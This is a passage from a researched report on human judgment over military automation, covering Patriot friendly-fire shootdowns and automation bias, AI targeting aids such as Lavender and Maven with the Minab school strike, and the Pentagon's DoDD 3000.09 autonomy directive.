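decision time = (detection range − interception range) ÷ target speed − interceptor flight time − processing time

Suppose the radar detects an object 100 kilometres away and the interceptor must hit it 20 kilometres away. The interceptor flies at 1 kilometre per second, so it takes 20 seconds to get there. The software needs 10 seconds to establish and classify the track. A careful check takes the operator 40 seconds: 10 to examine the track and repeat the IFF query, and 30 to ask headquarters by radio. These figures, and the speeds in the table, are assumptions for illustration.

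| Object | Speed | Time until it is 20 km away | Time left to decide | After a 40-second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 1.5 km/s | 53 seconds | 23 seconds | 17 seconds too late |
| Anti-radiation missile | 0.8 km/s | 100 seconds | 70 seconds | 30 seconds to spare |
| Aircraft | 0.25 km/s | 320 seconds | 290 seconds | 250 seconds to spare |

If five ballistic missiles arrived together, one operator would have less than five seconds for each. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that defending against a mass attack requires a high level of automation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy likewise exempts some supervised defensive weapons from its special approval process.

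If another radar passed on the track at 150 kilometres, the crew would gain 33 seconds against the ballistic missile, giving them enough time in total for the 40-second check. A battery with poor communications loses both that extra time and the chance to ask what others can see.

Automatic fire is harder to justify in the case of the anti-radiation missile. The 70 seconds available are close to the minute available in the Tornado incident, and would allow one proper check if headquarters answered promptly.

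### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The panel estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

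Suppose there were one million such observations, and the software wrongly labelled one in 100,000 as a missile. It would produce ten false missile labels alongside the nine correct ones. A crew that believed every missile label would be wrong more than half the time, even though the software labelled 99.999% of friendly observations correctly. In a war with 500 enemy missiles, the same ten errors would be only 2% of the missile labels, and trusting the software would make much more sense.

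The panel similarly criticized the Army's largely automatic procedures for using Patriot, which suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It wanted operators to have more control. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem.

### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

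Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the first guidance to units was not to use it.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* reports that Patriots also fired at false targets in that war, and Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft. But the Army came home very confident in the system, and it then gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him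 that his paper had predicted everything.

The general in charge of air defence asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and are slow to work out what is happening when it fails. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, a fully automatic one.

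### Automation bias in experiments

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) names automation bias as a major cause of the shootdowns. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. People may follow bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

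In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But these rates measure reliance more than bias, because changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Participants got only 2.65 of five practice questions right on average, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason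 to accept help.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison focuses on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves.

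The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. Some of those rounds had correct advice, so the rates for rounds in which the AI was wrong are more useful. In those rounds, cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap. The estimates adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

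This is good evidence that the groups differed, but much weaker evidence that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure looks too high. They meant to count only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine test conditions, there would be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the paper counts 1,592. The 45% therefore seems to include people who kept a correct answer after the AI had agreed with it.

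The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the AI or analyst was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is accurate, but it would not have protected a Patriot crew whose own army had told them to trust the system.

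The experiment also tested only errors of commission, but in automatic mode the danger is often that a person fails to stop an attack, which is an error of omission. And none of the participants thought a missile was about to hit them.

Research outside the armed forces is mixed on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks like their real jobs, perhaps because they had more reason to check the advice. The Patriot crews had a very strong reason to check, but they had little time and few ways to do so.

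"Bias" may therefore be the wrong word for what the crews did. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell soldiers to trust a system too much, the error comes from senior commanders, not from an operator's bias. Hawley largely agrees about who is to blame, and traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

### People also shoot the wrong target

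In July 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane would. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct information from the system.

Ding's account makes that doubtful, because the sailors may not have distrusted the computer at all. The display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare altitude readings from different times, in their heads or on paper. An engineer who had served in combat had argued fiercely for such an indicator. Aegis may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane that was landing. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received information about the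 wrong aircraft.

The Vincennes crew had about four minutes between first seeing the airliner on radar and firing, several times longer than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had, but more time helps only if people can use it to get clear information.

There were other mistakes in the 2003 war. On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired at it. Nobody was hurt. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated*, coalition aircraft may have attacked friendly Kurdish fighters and US special forces on 6 April, even though the aircraft were coordinating with troops on the ground.

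These cases refute the idea that a human decision is safe in itself, but they do not show that automatic mode was safer. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, and nobody knows how the same crews would have done without automation. They might have spared both aircraft, but they might also have let some of the nine ballistic missiles through.

### What better training and design can fix

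The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to approve each engagement explicitly. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, this setting would have prevented that launch, because readying a launcher would no longer have fired a missile. It would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew apparently chose to fire. Requiring approval for each engagement also brings back the problem of having too little time to decide when many missiles arrive together.

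There is less evidence on training. Hawley's team tried a course in which expert instructors gave soldiers from a Patriot unit repeated, demanding practice. He reports good results but gives no figures. The Army bought more training equipment but did not adopt the teaching method. By 2017 it was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, soldiers still changed jobs before they became experts, and similar errors occurred in tests when events did not go as expected.

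Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference in 2003, because they would still have had very little time and information. Testers had already discovered that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. Like Ding, Hawley wants designers to work with operators earlier, but he puts more faith in expertise. Training is more likely to help when a skilled operator can see evidence on the screen that contradicts the classification, but in the Tornado case the most useful evidence was not on the screen.

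Some of the most promising remedies therefore have little to do with the operator's attitude to machines. The Army gave battalion command posts satellite radios and improved the software that identifies aircraft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). The British recommended checking the IFF after every take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The RAF already had procedures for flying home with a broken IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know that theirs had failed.

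## Gaza and Iran: people approving targets that software suggests

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, because a missile seemed to be flying at them. An air force that plans to bomb a house or a depot often has days or weeks to find out who is inside. But in Gaza and Iran, software helped produce long lists of targets very quickly. The people approving them reportedly spent seconds on each one in Gaza, and in Iran they relied on a file that was about ten years out of date.

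### How a decision-support system works

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes targets or plans but does not fire a weapon. Designs vary, but most follow roughly the same sequence:

1. **Data:** the system takes in satellite images, drone video, phone records, intercepted messages and older intelligence files.
2. **Score or match:** software compares the data with a description of a target. It may rate how likely a man is to be a fighter, find a shape that resembles a missile launcher, or match a location with a database entry that labels it military.
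3. **List:** whatever passes a threshold goes onto a list of proposed targets.
4. **Check:** a person approves or rejects each proposal.
5. **Strike:** a crew attacks the approved target, often with an ordinary bomb or missile.

The US armed forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. In a March 2026 video, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed it identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for commanders to consider. According to ABC 17 News, Stanley said the same work used to take eight or nine systems.

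Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led US Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can, according to Task & Purpose. But in Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects only about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the present system.

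Rules written for autonomous weapons, such as the Pentagon's directive, may not cover software that only suggests targets, because the software does not attack anything itself and a person formally selects each target by approving it. If a ship then fires a cruise missile at the approved coordinates, the strike counts as having a human in the loop.

The software still affects who comes under attack. Officers have less reason to look at places that aren't on its list, and the places on the list are already labelled as military when officers see them. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an essay from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that governments need to understand how these systems change what commanders see and how quickly they act.

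Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House draft would make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions on the use of force. A treaty that binds most states, though not the United States, requires them to check that new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful. But according to The Cove, lawyers still debate whether a decision-support system needs a new review each time its supplier updates or retrains the model. The duties of distinction and precaution apply with or without a new review.

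### Lavender in Gaza

The main public account of such a system in use is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, based on information from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli army used the system, also called Lavender, after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The investigation reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects to be killed.

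By Abraham's account, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the rating, as could changing phones or addresses often. These are weak clues in a war, since families who flee bombing also change addresses. The army set the minimum rating at which a person counted as a target, so it could add people to the list by lowering that minimum.

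About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% were linked to the armed groups. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

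Checking that a target was male could reveal some mistakes, because the groups' armed wings have no women, so any woman on the list had to be there by mistake. But it could not reveal the mistake if the target was a male civilian with a high score or a man carrying a militant's old phone.

Whether an error rate of 10% seems high depends on what is counted. The list reportedly reached 37,000 names at its peak. If a tenth were wrong, the army had marked about 3,700 people by mistake, which is only 0.16% of the Gaza residents who were not militants. Software can therefore be right about more than 99.8% of non-militants and still produce a list on which one name in ten is wrong. The rate also doesn't count relatives and neighbours, whom a bomb may kill even when the name is right.

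The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but disputed nearly everything else. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and dismissed the magazine's figures as "baseless in fact", The Cove reports. It also said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military's position is that the data is only advisory and people make the key decisions.

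Both sides could be partly right, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did. An officer with hundreds of names to clear might skip an independent examination that a directive requires. Neither the written directive nor the accounts of six anonymous officers can establish how often officers across the army carried out that examination. Logs of how long each approval took and how many names the analysts rejected would do much to settle the question.

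Later work has mostly reinterpreted the same testimony. Peter Layton, in a January 2025 article for RUSI that The Cove discusses, argued that such systems favour whatever is easy to quantify and push users towards easier targets and towards acting. The Cove's own 2026 article still treats the review time, the error rate and the length of the list as disputed. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), asks states for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and for immediate transparency about what their forces use. The moratorium would clearly cover Lavender as the officers describe it, but whether it would cover software that only sorts satellite images depends on how one reads "basis".

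### Maven in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. US forces used Maven to plan their campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Bloomberg reported that the software cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The article isn't a strong source, so the figure is best treated as rough. It also counts strikes, not targets, and one target may take several strikes. Staff wouldn't have had to check everything that day, since planners can prepare much of a target list beforehand.

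One target on the first day was a compound in Minab, in southern Iran, where American records showed a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The records were out of date, and one of the buildings was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school. It was Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. The teachers had heard that war had begun and were sending the children home, but many parents had not arrived when at least two missiles hit the school. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), a casualty record by a British group that documents civilian harm, lists 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

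The school was not hard to recognise. It had once been part of the military base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

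The rest of the compound may not have been military either. Minab's mayor said that the troops had left and that the base had been closed for about 15 years. doc.surf's *2026 Minab school attack* adds that the compound's four guard posts were gone by 2016. The mayor is an official of the country under attack, so his account needs caution, but the missing guard posts support it.

### What the inquiries have found about the software

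A UN fact-finding mission found that an American airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, and saw reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation also held the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). People briefed on that investigation said Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also reported a probable intelligence error on the target list.

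Neither inquiry has publicly established what part Maven played. The military investigators examined whether AI was to blame. Their findings went to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by 23 October. An official told KEYT that the further delay was due to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

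The public information about Maven's part comes from anonymous sources. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven's recommendations for the first day had included the site, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials had ignored the warnings.

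The two accounts are compatible, even though the staff trusted the software too much in one and overrode it in the other. A busy officer may accept a recommendation because it comes from the system, and click past its warning because half the entries carry one. The software did not order or carry out the attack in either account.

It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without Maven. In 1999, with no AI involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners got the location of their intended target wrong and their databases failed to show that the embassy had moved. The mistake in Minab also began with people, who left a school on file as a military site for about a decade. If Maven contributed, it probably did so by passing on the old label quickly, among so many entries that nobody stopped to look at it.

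### How many people a proper check takes

One officer could check 1,000 proposed targets in 5.6 hours, within a single shift, at 20 seconds each, the time reported for Lavender. At ten minutes each, the work would take 167 hours. To finish it within a day, a force would have to keep about seven posts filled around the clock.

The table repeats the calculation for other review times. The last column applies if 1,000 new targets arrive every day. Each post then needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, as does each seat in a drone crew.

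| Time per target | Hours of work per 1,000 targets | Posts filled around the clock | Staff needed to keep it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 30 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 88 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 83 | 350 |

A rule that requires a real review therefore also requires enough staff to do the review. Commanders who adopt the rule without that staff have to strike fewer targets or let reviewers break it. Requiring a second approver doubles the number of reviewers needed. Covering breaks and leave would add more staff, as would the analysts who supply fresh images or translations.

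Checking targets would still take few people by the standards of a large armed force, especially when the targets are buildings, which can be checked weeks ahead. At ten minutes each, four people could check 1,000 buildings in little more than a working week. At the same rate, the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly produced would have kept 154 people busy for one week, which would be a large staff but a possible one for a national army.

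The United States had already hired people for part of this work. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had more than 160 staff working on preventing and assessing civilian harm, many of them well integrated into planning and targeting, according to Just Security. If all of them had spent one 40-hour week on a list of 1,000 targets, they could have given each target more than six hours. Few could have dropped their other duties, but a small fraction of them could have given each target ten minutes in that week.

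The department then began shutting down the program despite a legal requirement to maintain it, according to a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. If that's right, the shortage of reviewers resulted partly from deliberate decisions.

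### Whether a quick approval is human judgment

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They said the concern goes beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

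The five witnesses listed for what was probably the same hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None was a Pentagon official. The nearest thing to an official answer is a general statement that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had made in March. He said AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Newswav).

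The witnesses could accept all of that. They object that a person can make the final decision while exercising little judgment. Just Security warns that human oversight can become a "procedural formality" if operators defer to the software, and gives Lavender as its example. Automation bias makes this more likely, but an officer ordered to adopt the list can approve it without any such bias.

Defenders of the present arrangement, such as David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, instead distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. David Petraeus, another retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, since nobody has reported otherwise, but a human's approval doesn't show whether that person had any way of finding out that the building was a school.

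A more subtle defence is that Israeli commanders exercised judgment earlier, when they looked at a sample, accepted an error rate of about 10% and released the lists. They did make a decision, and they can answer for it. This resembles Nasu's argument that a commander may exercise judgment before releasing an attack drone. However, Nasu wanted the commander to make sure that no civilians were in the area. The commanders in Abraham's account knew that about one name in ten was wrong, but not which. They had judged the list as a whole, while the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target.

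A practical test of human approval is whether the reviewer would have rejected a bad target. As the officers described it, the review of Lavender's targets would have caught the software picking a woman, but almost no other mistake. In Minab, an officer who looked at a recent image or searched for the name of the site would have rejected the target, but one who saw only the old record would have approved it. Under this test, the number of seconds spent on a review matters less than what the reviewer can see and whether a doubt stops the strike.

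The same test is relevant to legal responsibility. An honest mistake about a target is not automatically a violation, and the Asser Institute notes that whether it is one depends heavily on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument is strong here because the checks were so easy. It would be weaker if the target were a missile launcher that might drive away in five minutes.

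### Testing the remedies

**A minimum review time** is the simplest rule to write. At ten minutes per target, one post can approve at most 144 targets a day, so a commander who wants more must provide more reviewers. This would have ruled out the 20-second approvals that Abraham reported. But it might not have saved the school in Minab, because an officer given ten minutes to review a target would still see the same wrong label. Reviewers could also spend the ten minutes doing something else. And the rule would need an exception for mobile or urgent targets, and commanders might come to use that exception for ordinary ones.

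Requiring **independent evidence** addresses the fault more directly. The Cove suggests that a legal officer ask, before each strike, whether the force could recognise the target as lawful from evidence that did not come from the AI. It also proposes a second approver for riskier strikes. If ten of 1,000 database entries are out of date, a second approver who reads the same database will pass all ten, as the first did. A reviewer who compares the entries with recent images and spots four in five changes will miss two.

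It is hard to make sure that evidence is independent. Two reports may both go back to one old file, much as two Patriot radars may have picked up the same interference before the F/A-18 shootdown. Independent evidence is also much easier to find for a building than for a person. A photograph can show a playground, but not whether a man belongs to an armed group, so properly checking a Lavender target would have meant reading the intelligence behind the score. Officers presumably skipped this because it takes far longer than looking at a picture.

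CNN's report suggests a further condition. If the platform did warn its users that the data was old, the warning also needed to have a consequence. A system could remove a target from the list if nobody has verified it for more than, say, a year, and restore it only after someone has checked it again. Senior officers could still override the block, but they would have to sign for the override.

**Records of rejected proposals** would show whether reviewers ever refuse a target, though they would not prevent a bad strike at the time. If a list is known to be about 10% wrong, an effective review of 1,000 names should reject about 100. If it rejects only ten, at least 90 or so errors have got through. When nobody knows the true error rate, a low rejection rate is ambiguous because the software may be good. A force could test its reviewers by adding a few known non-targets to the list during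 exercises and counting how many they approve. It would have to avoid setting a quota for rejections, because reviewers could meet it by refusing names at random.

The Cove's version would log the model, its confidence score and the evidence the reviewer used for every AI-derived strike. Current US practice appears to fall well short of that. In February 2024 US forces carried out dozens of strikes in Iraq and Syria with help from AI, and one of them killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman. When later asked about AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. In November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and protections for civilians, which the department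 will struggle to answer if it does not log when it uses the software.

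## The Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons

The main American policy on human control of weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), applies to armed systems such as guided missiles, attack drones and automatic guns. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed drones and anything that isn't a weapon system, including software like Maven, which only suggests targets. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

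The directive requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon or require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says it left out the phrase "human in the loop" on purpose (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

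People have misread the policy since the first version appeared in 2012. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Human Rights Watch called it a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and that some Pentagon leaders treated its review process as a barrier to building them. As recently as June 2026, an official wrongly told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

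### Judgment before the launch

Human judgment over the use of force does not mean steering the weapon by hand. The Congressional Research Service explains it as a broader part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Horowitz gives four examples:

- **A ship's gun:** the Navy's Phalanx has defended ships at close range since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles or aircraft approach at once. Judgment lies in the commander's permission to use the gun and the sailor's decision to switch modes.
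- **An air-to-air missile:** a pilot fires it where enemy jamming blocks communications. Its software then looks for an aircraft and attacks, and nobody can overrule it after launch.
- **An uncrewed combat aircraft:** a commander sends it into a war zone with permission to attack enemy bombers, and it launches its own missiles when it identifies them.
- **An autonomous tank:** it would meet so many kinds of targets and surroundings that Horowitz expects it to need close oversight and a narrow mission.

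Horowitz thinks the missile differs from existing ones only in having a smarter seeker. That understates the change if the pilot has not picked out an aircraft before firing, because the software then chooses which one to attack. But his broader point is sound, because soldiers cannot call back an artillery shell either, and they have always been legally expected to exercise judgment before firing it.

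### Testing and two senior reviews

The directive requires all weapons it covers to pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who tries to defeat them. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test again after changes to the software. A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator.

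The controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. This rule addresses the problem in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which an officer ordered Patriot launchers to ready status without expecting one to fire.

Autonomous weapons also need senior approval at two stages unless they are exempt. All three officials have to agree each time.

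| Stage | Who must approve | Main things they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgment, limits the time and area of attacks and accounts for risks to non-targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review are ready. |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests have shown how well the weapon works in realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Operators have adequate training, and the full legal review is complete. |

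A working group of Pentagon lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff advises the three officials but does not decide. Nobody from outside the government sits on it.

The directive does not restrict research, prototyping or early experiments, and the first review comes after them. The second review comes before fielding, which covers any operational use, so a weapon used in war needs this review even if the Pentagon calls it a prototype.

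It is unclear whether any weapon has gone through this process. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not required a senior review for any weapon. Horowitz later confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the 2023 revision the Pentagon stopped answering the question, and a spokesperson said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). Outsiders know of no weapon that the reviewers have approved or refused, so they can't tell whether the reviewers are strict.

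### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews, though they still go through testing and legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment
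- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming

Horowitz defends the exemptions for defensive and non-lethal systems because, he says, existing reviews make them safe enough and armed forces have used automatic defences for decades. The Patriot shootdowns weaken that argument. Patriot is the kind of defensive weapon the second exemption covers, and a senior reviewer could have insisted that the Army repair the fault testers had already found.

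The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is more open to abuse. Scharre (2023) notes in *NOTEWORTHY* that it does not require the weapon to be stopping a sudden or massed attack. The drone analyst Zak Kallenborn told Breaking Defense (2023) that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. A robot dog that carries supplies could have an automatic cannon without senior approval, and could fire it if it wandered near enemy tanks. The directive would treat the tanks as equipment, even though they have soldiers inside.

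The armed service that wants a weapon submits it for review, so in practice the service makes the first judgment about whether the weapon is exempt. Officials must document each exemption, and the working group advises if a service asks. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, thinks the paperwork will help stop weapons from missing a review they need, because the earlier version did not make buyers consider whether a weapon was exempt.

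The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that need or set an expiry date for a waiver. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, which are in a separate part of the directive. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it grants a waiver.

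### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense made only administrative changes to the 2012 text in 2017. The 2023 revision changed more, although Horowitz described it at the time as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". The table compares the clauses that matter most for human control.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | To provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
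| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Exempt supervised defences | At a crewed base or aboard a crewed platform | Also at a distance over a network, and in defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
| Modified weapons | No explicit test for when a change needs a new senior review | New review if the software, mission, setting, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
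| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank |
| Who can request a waiver | Three senior officials together | Any one of four senior officials |
| Legal review under a waiver | Still required | No explicit exception |

Removing the rule on lost links may change little in practice, though it looks alarming given the war in Ukraine, where jamming is one of the main reasons to give drones more autonomy. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review.

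The change to the legal review is also smaller than it looks. A waiver can now excuse the senior officials from checking that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, but the services must still carry out the review, because that duty is in another paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover.

The change allowing supervision over a network matters more. Under the 2012 exemption, people were near the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Breaking Defense interprets the new version as letting the weapon keep firing when the network fails and the distant operator can no longer see what it is doing. The directive's definitions give some reason to doubt this, because operators of a supervised weapon must be able to stop it even after a failure, and the listed causes of failure include jamming and poor communications. A weapon that nobody can stop once the enemy jams the link arguably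 doesn't qualify as operator-supervised, so it would not be exempt.

Human Rights Watch objects to the weaker wording on testing and to the removal of several references to "control". An official told the group that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The group prefers "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the mental decision to use it.

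The group also fears that a narrower definition of "unintended engagement" leaves out accidental damage to civilian infrastructure. That fear seems overstated, because both versions of the definition include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

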